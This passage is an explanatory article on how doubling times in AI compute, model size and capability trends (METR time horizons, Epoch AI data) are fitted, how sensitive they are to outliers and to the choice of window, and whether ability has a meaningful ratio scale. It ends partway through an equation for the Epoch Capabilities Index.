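# Fitted doubling times in AI compute and capability trends

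## What a doubling time is and how it is computed

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. Demographers and financial analysts have long used the measure, and people who follow artificial intelligence now apply it to many trends, from the computation used to train a model to the length of the tasks a model can finish. One well-known figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the length of software tasks the leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

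That figure summarises past data under an assumed curve. Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models (models that held the record when they came out) from 2019 to 2025. They plotted the logarithm of each model's result against its release date and fitted the straight line closest to the points. Its slope corresponds to one doubling every 207 days, or roughly seven months. Some models fall above the line and some below it, so 207 days is the steady rate that best fits all the data, not an observed interval between doublings. Because the calculation assumes steady growth, it would also give a doubling time for a series that had sped up or stalled halfway.

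The fit also contains no information about dates after the last model in it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, fits the same kind of line to METR's results and extends it to the dates when the task length would reach a working day, a week, a month and a year. The paper labels those dates an extrapolation, valid only if the trend continues, and "not a forecast of product replacement".

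### Constant growth on a logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in each equal period of time, and linearly when it gains the same amount. Something that doubles every seven months grows by about 10.4 per cent a month. Each month's gain enlarges the base for the next, so seven months of growth compound to 100 per cent rather than 73. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) stress that each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, which people tend to underrate. For example, a step from 8 to 16 adds 8, the total accumulated until then.

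Exponential data are hard to read on a chart with a linear scale. Kwa and colleagues measured 2 seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. On a chart one metre high with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit a third of a millimetre above the bottom edge, and most of the models between them would fall within the lowest few centimetres.

A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal distances to equal multiples. The step from 1 minute to 2 takes up as much height as the step from 100 minutes to 200. GPT-2 and o3 differ by a factor of 3,300, or a little under 12 doublings, and each doubling takes up about a twelfth of the chart's height. The dates on the horizontal axis remain evenly spaced.

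On such a chart constant growth is a straight line, and the algebra is short. If a quantity starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

and taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d

The right-hand side is the equation of a straight line in t. Its height at the start is log₂ h₀ and its slope is 1/d, in doublings per month. The doubling time is one divided by the slope, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the points bend upward on a logarithmic axis, the doubling time is getting shorter and the growth is superexponential. If they flatten, the doubling time is getting longer. For a falling line, the same division gives a halving time. For example, O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult technical challenge has been shrinking by half every three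 months.

The growth factor expresses the same slope in another way, as the number of times larger the quantity becomes in a year. A year holds 12/d doubling times, so

growth factor = 2^(12/d)

with d in months. Going the other way, d is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. For a few values of d the formula gives:

| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Increase per year | Time to grow tenfold |
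|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1,055% | 11 months |
| 6 months | 4× | 300% | 20 months |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 228% | 23 months |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 41% | 80 months |

The growth factor and the percentage increase are easy to confuse. A quantity that grows by 228 per cent in a year ends at 3.28 times its starting size, because the increase is added to the original 100 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues correctly convert a seven-month doubling time to annual growth of over 200 per cent, or more than a tripling.

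The annual growth factor is also far from proportional to the doubling time. Shortening a doubling time from 24 months to 23 raises the factor from 1.41 to 1.44, while shortening it from 4 months to 3 raises it from 8 to 16. Small disagreements about the doubling time of a fast trend therefore imply large differences in annual growth. Even rounding can matter over several years. Kwa and colleagues report a doubling time of 207 days, which is 6.8 months, or seven when rounded. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 207 days grows about 450-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold.

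### The quantities on the vertical axis

The calculation works for any positive quantity, and four appear most often in charts of AI progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, is the number of values in the model that are set by training. A benchmark score is typically the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model gets right. A time horizon, the quantity behind the seven-month figure, is the length of task at which a model is estimated to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, and METR estimates the horizon from a curve that it fits to the model's successes and failures on tasks of known length.

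O'Neill and colleagues report that training compute doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, which means it grew by a factor of between 4 and 5.3 per year. They compare this with Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Like Kwa and colleagues, they calculated their doubling times by fitting exponential curves to historical data.

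Benchmark scores are harder to describe with a doubling time, because a score that stops at 100 per cent cannot keep doubling. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by points rather than multiples. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this lets Epoch draw on many tests at once but makes the index harder to interpret than a length of time. A straight line through ECI values on an ordinary axis has a slope in points per year, so it does not give a doubling time.

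Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, also point out that Moore's law is based on a physical quantity, transistor counts, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. The trend in horizons is therefore a line fitted to points that are themselves estimates. METR estimates each model's horizon from its results on the tasks, and uses release dates only afterwards, when it plots the horizons and fits the line. No assumption about growth over time goes into the individual estimates, so the upward trend in the chart is a pattern in the data.

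Kwa and colleagues date each model by the day its developer first publicly announced it. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose original versions OpenAI had withdrawn, they tested the closest versions still available and kept the original dates.

### Fitting the line, step by step

Six published values are enough to show the whole procedure. They come from Time Horizon 1.1, the revised time horizons that METR released in January 2026 after enlarging its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. The six models were selected for illustration, and the fit through them is not METR's own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the estimates, records the correction of a calculation mistake on 3 March 2026. The January values are therefore not the latest, but the method is the same for either set. GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 are OpenAI's models, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

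| Model | Release date | Days after GPT-4 | 50% time horizon (minutes) | log₂ of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.907 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.919 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 6.658 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.741 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.322 |

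Taking base-2 logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a difference of 1 in the last column is one doubling. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 6.5 doublings apart. Counting days from any fixed date converts the release dates to numbers.

The next step is to regress the logarithms on the days. Ordinary least squares, the method that Kwa and colleagues use, picks the line for which the squared vertical gaps between points and line have the smallest sum. With t for the day, y for the logarithm, and t̄ and ȳ for their averages, the slope of that line is

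slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The average day is 690, or 1 February 2025. The numerator is 4,044.1 and the denominator is 616,790, so the slope is 0.006557 doublings per day. The reciprocal is 152.5 days per doubling, almost exactly five months, which is equivalent to a growth factor of 5.3 per year.

The doubling time of 152.5 days is an average trend, and individual models fall above or below the fitted line. The line is at 83 minutes on the release date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR measured 60, and at 287 minutes on that of Claude Opus 4.5, where METR measured 320. The horizons in the table also don't rise steadily, since Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 with a shorter horizon.

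Natural logarithms and logarithms to base 10 give the same doubling time, provided that one divides the logarithm of 2 in the chosen base by the slope. Measuring horizons in hours instead of minutes would lower every point by the same distance on the logarithmic axis and leave the slope unchanged. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor also has no effect, so if all six values were ten times too high, the doubling time would still be 152.5 days. Kwa and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Their models' horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80 per cent success rate than at 50 per cent, yet the doubling times of the two series were nearly equal, at 204 and 207 days. Because a doubling time depends only on the slope of the line, two trends with the same doubling time can describe very different levels of ability.

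### The leverage of a distant point

Leave GPT-4 out and repeat the calculation with the other five models. The doubling time falls from 152.5 days to 117.9, or from five months to a little under four, and the growth factor rises from 5.3 to 8.6. Leaving out any other single model changes far less:

| Model left out | Leverage in the six-point fit | Doubling time without it (days) |
|---|---|---|
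| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 117.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.17 | 152.0 |
| o3 | 0.18 | 153.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.19 | 151.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 155.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 | 155.1 |

This happens because the same change to a data point tilts a fitted line more when the point is further from the average date. Five of the models came out within nine months of one another, and GPT-4 came out almost two years before the earliest of them. GPT-4's release date is 690 days from the average, compared with 23 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

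Statisticians put a number on this. The leverage of a point in a straight-line fit is

leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

where n is the number of points and the sum runs over all of them. It depends on the dates alone and not on the measured values. Its practical meaning is simple: if one moves a point up by one doubling and fits again, the line at that date moves up by the leverage. For GPT-4 this is 0.94 of a doubling, so the line follows the point almost wherever it goes. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, because such a line has two free quantities, a height and a slope, and GPT-4 takes nearly half of that total. With GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and nothing in between, the doubling time would be 151 days. The four other measurements change the answer by little more than a day.

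METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite lowered GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The difference is under two minutes of human working time, but the ratio, which is what matters on a logarithmic axis, is 1.54. With 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and the other five values unchanged, the six-point doubling time would be 170.7 days rather than 152.5. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon were raised by the same factor instead, from 60 minutes to about 93, the doubling time would change only to 152.0 days.

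A high-leverage point can also hide its own error, because it pulls the fitted line toward itself. GPT-4 is the closest of the six models to the line, about a tenth of a doubling away, but it would be close almost whatever its value. Looking for points far from the line will therefore not reveal an error in GPT-4's value.

This alone is not a reason to drop GPT-4. If growth was steady throughout, an early point is valuable because a longer span makes the fitted slope less sensitive to errors in single measurements. Suppose the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was really 494 minutes rather than 320, which is well inside METR's range of 170 to 729 minutes. The six-point doubling time would fall by 7 days, to 146, while the five-point one, which excludes GPT-4, would fall by 24 days, to 94. Without GPT-4, the series spans only nine months and less than two and a half doublings, so Claude Opus 4.5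 has a much larger effect on the slope. If that model is dropped too, the remaining four give a doubling time of 98 days.

If growth was not steady, the two fits measure different things. The horizon doubled every 174 days on average between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 118 days when only the five models after GPT-4 are fitted. The 152.5-day figure combines a slower period with a faster one, and the weight of each depends on when the models were released. Because no model falls in the gap of almost two years after GPT-4, the six points cannot show when the pace changed, or whether GPT-4 was simply a little above the trend at the time. METR's own fits include models from that gap, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, but their doubling times also depend on where the series begins: 196 days from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024.

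## How the choice of systems and years changes the number

Anyone who fits a doubling time must first choose which systems to plot and which years to cover (the fitting window). Most analysts of AI trends plot the frontier, every system that passes some test of notability, or the systems of a single company. The choice of systems and years can change the result much more than random error in the data does. For training compute between 2012 and 2022, analysts using overlapping sets of systems have published doubling times of 3.4 months, about six months, and more than two years.

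A frontier series follows the largest training runs. A series of all notable systems also includes many smaller ones, so its fitted line is lower on the chart. If compute grows at the same rate in small and large projects, the two lines are parallel and give the same doubling time. The doubling times differ when the mix of small and large projects changes over the years. If a dataset holds mostly small academic experiments in its early years and mostly large industrial projects in its later ones, its fitted line rises faster than compute grew in either group.

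### Training compute from 2012 to 2022

The 3.4-month figure comes from *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They plotted 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind published in late 2017. They included results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. Where they could, they counted the operations in the network directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and running time, usually assuming that the chips reached a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet the two methods differ by 7 per cent. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the series' growth of more than 300,000-fold.

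Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to learn from data, report experiments, improve on earlier results and be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations or use in an important product. They used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, whose importance was harder to assess. The 98 systems from 2010 onwards gave a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Starting in 2012, as OpenAI had done, changed this only to 5.7 months.

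Compute grows about 200,000-fold in five years if it doubles every 3.4 months, but about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months. To find out why the two estimates differ, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over the years that OpenAI's analysis covered. They also separated "large-scale" systems, which had used far more compute than others of their time, from the remaining "regular-scale" systems. The table gives the doubling times in months, with the number of systems in parentheses.

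| Window | All systems | Regular-scale only | Large-scale only (from late 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (93) | 5.7 (72) | 10.7 (19) |

A sample twice as large, chosen by a different rule, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months over the years OpenAI studied. OpenAI's figure was a fair description of those years, and most of the disagreement comes from the four years that followed.

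In the first column, compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 months in the second, but the doubling time for the whole decade is longer than both. The line for the first period reaches about 10²¹ FLOP at the end of 2017, while the line for the second period starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹. A single line fitted to all 93 systems spans that drop, so it is flatter than either of the shorter lines. The doubling time of a long window can therefore lie outside the range of the doubling times within it.

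Sevilla and colleagues suggest that a single trend may have slowed after 2017, or that a group of very large systems may have split off from the main trend in late 2015. In the second case, OpenAI fitted one line to a mixture of two groups. They favour the second explanation, partly because a single trend had failed to continue past 2017 and partly because companies had started spending far more on a few projects than earlier trends implied. They cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million.

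The evidence for separating large-scale from regular-scale systems is weaker than it looks in the table. The team first picked out the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced the selection. A looser threshold raises the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32 but lengthens their doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. The doubling time therefore depends little on where the boundary is drawn, but this doesn't show that there are two groups. In the regular-scale column, as in the first, the overall doubling time (5.7 months) is longer than the doubling time in either period (4.5 and 4.2 months). Removing the large-scale systems shrinks the drop at the end of 2017 but doesn't eliminate it. The team write that they are not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

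### The AlphaGo outliers

A fitted doubling time can depend heavily on the date at which the window closes, as AlphaGo Zero and a sibling program, AlphaGo Master, show. Both came out in 2017, at the very end of OpenAI's series, where a high point raises the fitted slope most. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov extended that series with seven later systems and concluded that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues report that he found GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implied a doubling time of more than two years. AlphaGo Zero was at the end of one window and the start of the next, so it made growth look fast up to 2017 and slow afterwards.

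Such cases have an especially large effect when only record-setting systems are included, because after one system sets a very high record, later systems are left out until one beats it. Between 2016 and 2022, Sevilla and colleagues count seven record-setting systems with the two AlphaGo programs included and nine without them, since excluding those two lets four others in. Their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the pair and 7.5 months without it, but their text gives one year with the pair. They advise against fitting lines to record-setters because a few outliers are likely to dominate the result.

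Epoch AI had the same problem in 2024 and changed its rule. It now counts a system as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute on the day it came out, so one very large system can displace only one other. Including the AlphaGo programs still changes the result. Frontier compute grew 3.3-fold a year after 2018 with them and 4.2-fold without them, which corresponds to doubling times of 7.0 and 5.8 months. Epoch leaves them out because most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unusual in machine learning.

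The compute estimates themselves can also change. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies that AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's current table of systems since 2010 lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, more than 200 times lower. The new figure may be lower because it leaves out the simulated games. With it, the increase since AlexNet shrinks to about 1,400-fold, and the doubling time between the two systems lengthens from 3.3 months to 5.8. By the table's figures, AlphaGo Zero was also not the largest system of its day, since Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute a year earlier.

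### Training compute since 2022

By 2024 Epoch AI's database had three times as many compute estimates as in 2022, and Epoch fitted trends to many combinations of systems and years from it. It reported growth factors, which the table converts to doubling times. Every period ends in May 2024.

| Systems | Start of window | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable systems | 2010 | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
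| All notable systems | February 2022 | 4.4 | 5.6 months |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo outliers | 2018 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5 | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0 | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 | 5 | 5.2 months |
| Meta AI's largest models | July 2015 | 7 | 4.3 months |

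Notable language models stand out with a doubling time of 3.7 months, which Epoch attributes to their small start. The first models built on the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, used far less compute than the largest systems of 2017, and their developers spent the next three years catching up. A fit that starts in 2017 combines this catch-up with the growth of the frontier itself. After mid-2020, when language models had become the largest systems of any kind, they grew about as fast as the frontier had already been growing. Extending the 3.7-month doubling time into later years would assume that catch-up growth could continue after language models had reached the frontier.

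The single-company figures are imprecise because they rest on few models. For OpenAI, Epoch's 90 per cent interval runs from 3-fold to 10-fold growth a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. A single-company series reflects one firm's budget and release schedule, but changes in the mix of developers can't affect it.

Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI*, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. The 90 per cent interval is 4-fold to 6-fold, or 6.0 to 4.6 months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI varied both the systems and the years, fitting the 5, 10 and 15 largest models and moving the start of the window between 2017 and 2019. The growth rate stayed much the same, so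 the frontier result for recent years no longer depends much on exactly which models and start year are chosen.

O'Neill and colleagues refitted Epoch's data for their 2026 paper and obtained a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.1 to 5.5, from 47 frontier models released between September 2010 and August 2024. The agreement with Epoch's 5.2 months shows that the method of fitting matters little, but it does not independently confirm the compute estimates, because both fits used Epoch's database.

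Their selection rules also affect the result. They kept only entries that Epoch labels "Confident", which may be why their compute series stops in 2024 while the METR series in the same paper runs to November 2025. They computed doubling times for 298 combinations of measure and subgroup, including compute, investment and patents, and discarded every fit in which the line explained less than half of the variation. A measure that had stalled or moved erratically would have failed that test, so the published list can include only trends that look exponential. For compute, the line explained 98 per cent of the variation, partly because a frontier series leaves out the lower-compute systems that scatter below the line. In the broader 2022 sample, the line explained 70 per cent. The narrow interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months therefore applies to frontier systems and does not reflect how the result might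 change under a different selection rule.

Most of the recent fits to frontier compute give a doubling time of between five and six months. Whether developers can keep up that pace depends on money, electricity and chips, which these fits do not include.

### Model size

The doubling time for parameter counts also depends on the choice of systems and years, especially for recent systems. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covers 238 systems, selected by nearly the same notability criteria as the compute study, and includes only the largest model from each paper. The number of parameters doubled every 39 months up to 2018. From 2018 to 2022 it doubled every 4.2 months if a single trend is fitted to all 129 systems from those years.

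That line spans a gap in the dataset, which has many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but almost none in between. Villalobos and colleagues therefore also fitted the two clusters separately. The 102 smaller systems doubled in size every 8 months. The 27 larger ones showed no trend. Their fitted doubling time was 209 months, but the fit explained none of the variation, and its interval included the possibility that systems were shrinking. Neither cluster came close to doubling every 4.2 months. Much of that speed comes from the upper cluster appearing partway through the window, beginning in 2020 with GPT-3, which was ten times the size of any earlier language model.

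To test whether chance could have produced the gap, they simulated 10,000 datasets with steady growth and random scatter. The probability of a gap as wide as the real one was around 1 in 100,000 for the whole dataset and 2 per cent for language models alone. The second figure is more relevant because the gap lies mostly among language models, and it makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out. They also warn that splitting a small sample by both date and size risks overfitting, which means drawing lines that follow quirks of the data.

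Growth in model size also sped up later than growth in compute, in 2018 rather than around 2015. One suggested explanation is a change in the sample. Language models have many parameters for the compute they use, and from 2018 they made up more of the field.

O'Neill and colleagues give a doubling time of 8.9 months for frontier models between 2010 and July 2024, with an interval of 7.2 to 11.6 months. The fit is much looser than the compute fit, although it uses the same database and nearly as many models.

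The doubling time for today's models is harder to estimate. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues could usually work out a system's size from its published design. Developers of leading commercial models have since stopped publishing such details, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. A current data series therefore has to leave out many of the largest models or rely on outsiders' guesses about their size.

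Sparse models cause a different problem because they have two sizes. A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of which openly available models people download, gives the example of Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters in total but only 32 billion active for each token. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters every time. From GPT-3 to Kimi K2, size grew nearly sixfold measured by total parameters, but fell by about four fifths measured by active parameters. In the 2022 series, early sparse models made the largest language models seem to shrink over time. The decline vanished when Villalobos and colleagues removed two sparse systems, Switch and GShard.

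Even when model sizes are known, the doubling time depends on whether it is calculated from the mean or the median. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose from 326 million to 406 million. These figures imply a doubling time of about 5 months for the mean and more than 6 years for the median, though both estimates are crude because they use only two dates. A small number of downloads of very large models raises the mean but hardly affects the median.

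### Windows in capability data

METR's time horizons have gone through the same kind of revision. The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). In the first version of that study, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11 per cent of the rate for 2019 to 2025 when the very short tasks were left out, so the starting year made little difference at that point. The paper also noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024.

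In January 2026, after adding the models of 2025, METR published doubling times for three start years, on both its old and new sets of tasks. The choice of start year now made a large difference. Figures in parentheses are 95 per cent confidence intervals, where METR gives them.

| Start of window | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth factor per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 |
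| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

The full-period figure had barely changed from the 207 days in the 2025 paper, but the two columns are not fully comparable. METR did not retest its three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which have high leverage on the slope, and reused their old values in the new series.

The doubling time fell from 196 days to 89 because both the window and the tasks changed. On the old tasks alone, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens it from 196 days to 109, and switching to the new tasks shortens it further to 89. Most of the change therefore comes from the window. Recent growth already looked faster on the old tasks, and the new tasks strengthened that impression by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raising them for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the added tasks probably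 have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. The number of record-setting models in the data also fell, from 17 to 11.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has likewise revised its doubling time for the length of cyber-security tasks that models can complete, from 8 months to 4.7. This raises the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The two figures alone don't show whether progress sped up between the estimates or the earlier data were too thin to reveal the pace. Distinguishing the two would require refitting both time windows on the same tasks.

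### Telling a change of pace from noise

A shorter window is the right choice if growth really did change, because the older data then describe a process that has ended. The price is precision. The standard error of a fitted slope, which is its typical error from random scatter, is

standard error = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of a point from the line, measured in doublings. If models appear at a steady rate, a shorter window has fewer points and less distance between them, and both make the slope less certain. Halving the window nearly triples the standard error.

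Suppose that time horizons double every seven months without any change of pace, that a new frontier model appears every two months, and that each model lands above or below the trend at random, with s equal to 0.34 of a doubling. That is the scatter of the six METR models in the worked example of the previous section. Scatter alone would then produce these results in 95 per cent of cases:

| Length of window | Models | Range of fitted doubling times |
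|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 36 | 6.7 to 7.3 months |
| 2 years | 12 | 5.9 to 8.7 months |
| 1 year | 6 | 4.5 to 16 months |

An analyst with only one year of data could report a doubling time of five months, or of a year, even if the underlying trend had not changed. Estimates from real data over short periods are similarly uncertain. When Epoch AI fitted only the notable systems released between February 2022 and May 2024, its central estimate of annual growth in training compute was 4.4-fold, close to the long-run rate, but the 90 per cent interval ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, equivalent to doubling times of 20 months and 3.4 months respectively.

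The problem is worse when the analyst picks the window after looking at the chart. In the example above, six years of steady growth contain six separate one-year windows, and the fastest will on average show a doubling time of about five months, which looks like an acceleration if reported alone. A test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time for a window fixed in advance will give at least one false alarm across six windows 26 per cent of the time. The chance is higher still if the analyst can also choose overlapping windows. Ordinary confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they are calculated as if the analyst had considered only the chosen window.

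A start date is easier to justify if the reason for choosing it is independent of the plotted data. Epoch AI's dashboard, for example, has a window that starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The date marks a known change in how developers build models, which gives a reason to expect a different slope. But the comparison changes the systems as well as the years, so it can't isolate the effect of the window.

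New data are a better safeguard. In March 2025, before the newest models in the latest fit, such as o3 and GPT-5, came out, METR's researchers raised the possibility that the trend had accelerated in 2024. The 89-day figure is therefore more than a pattern found in hindsight, but it also rests on the older models that prompted the idea. A cleaner test uses only the models released after that date, which include four of the six in the previous section's worked example, from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5. A line through these four has a doubling time of 136 days, faster than the 207 days of the original paper. But four points over seven months give only a rough estimate of the slope. With the same scatter as before, the 95 per cent range runs from about 90 to about 290 days, so these four models alone are not enough to distinguish the old trend from one nearly twice as fast.

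## What it means for a capability to double

Doubling training compute has a clear meaning because compute has a natural zero (a run with no operations) and a natural unit (one operation). A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP contains exactly as much arithmetic as two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ability has no natural zero or unit. A model that fails every problem on a mathematics test may still be able to do easier mathematics, and two weak chess programs don't add up to a strong one.

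*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) uses temperature to explain the difference. The step from 1°C to 2°C is the same size as any other one-degree step, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful. Statisticians call Kelvin a ratio scale and Celsius an interval scale. A scale that gives only order, such as a ranking, is ordinal.

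### Why a doubling time belongs to its metric

The argument against speaking of ability itself as doubling goes as follows:

1. A doubling time is a claim about ratios. If a quantity doubles every seven months, its value is always twice what it was seven months earlier.
2. Ratios on a scale describe the thing measured only if something about that thing picks out the scale, apart from the choice of unit.
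3. Tests of ability establish which of two models is better, but many different scales put the models in the same order.
4. Those scales give different doubling times for the same models on the same dates, and some give none.
5. A doubling time therefore describes the metric, unless there is a further reason to prefer that metric as a measure of ability.

The fourth step uses the algebraic fact that if h doubles every d months, then h^k doubles every d/k months. Suppose a model's score h starts at 60 and doubles every seven months. The table shows this score under four labels.

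| Scale | Start | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 | 7 months |
| h² | 3,600 | 14,400 | 57,600 | 230,400 | 3.5 months |
| √h | 7.7 | 11.0 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 14 months |
| log₂ h | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | none |

The base-2 logarithm of h grows linearly, rising by one every seven months. It would take 41 months to double from 5.9 and another 83 months to double again. These intervals depend on the unit, because the logarithm is 5.9 when h is written as 60 minutes but zero when it is written as 1 hour, and zero can't double.

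A FLOP count is a more natural measure of compute than its square, because the operations in two training runs add up. Ability is more like the "size" of a square. If the side doubles every seven months, the area doubles every three and a half. Both figures are correct, but the square's "size" has no doubling time until someone specifies whether it means side or area.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Someone defending a metric can accept the algebra but still argue that the metric's units mean something outside the test. That argument is weak for percentage scores and for Epoch's index, and much stronger for human working time.

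### Percentage scores

A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of problems solved, so a model that scores 20 per cent has solved twice as many as one that scores 10 per cent. But as Lewis points out, a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who gets four. The score also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a model at 10 per cent can double its score only three times, to 80 per cent, however much it improves.

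Expressing the same scores differently can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose the best models score 20, 50 and 80 per cent in three successive years. One can report the share of right answers, the share of wrong answers, or the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones).

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20% | 50% | 80% | 9 months, then 18 |
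| Odds of a right answer | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 6 months throughout |
| Wrong answers | 80% | 50% | 20% | 18 months, then 9 |

Progress is slowing by the first measure, steadily exponential by the second, and speeding up by the third, although all three use the same test results. The odds have no ceiling, but they measure success only on this set of questions. The same models would have different odds on a set with more easy questions.

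*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the units of benchmark scores, focuses mainly on the choice of questions. The designers of most benchmarks decide which tasks to include and how to weight them. If many of the tasks are about equally difficult, a small improvement at that level produces a large jump in the score. The essay's example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that then had 300 problems, so a rise of 20 percentage points meant 60 more problems solved. That rise could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or one new skill that 60 similar problems all required. The score is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at the problems.

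### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The ECI avoids the ceiling because its benchmarks differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a version with 39 benchmarks. By August 2026, according to Lewis, there were about 50, with results for about 200 models. Most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, so a simple average would mostly reflect which tests each model took. Epoch instead fits an equation from item response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together:

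score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))
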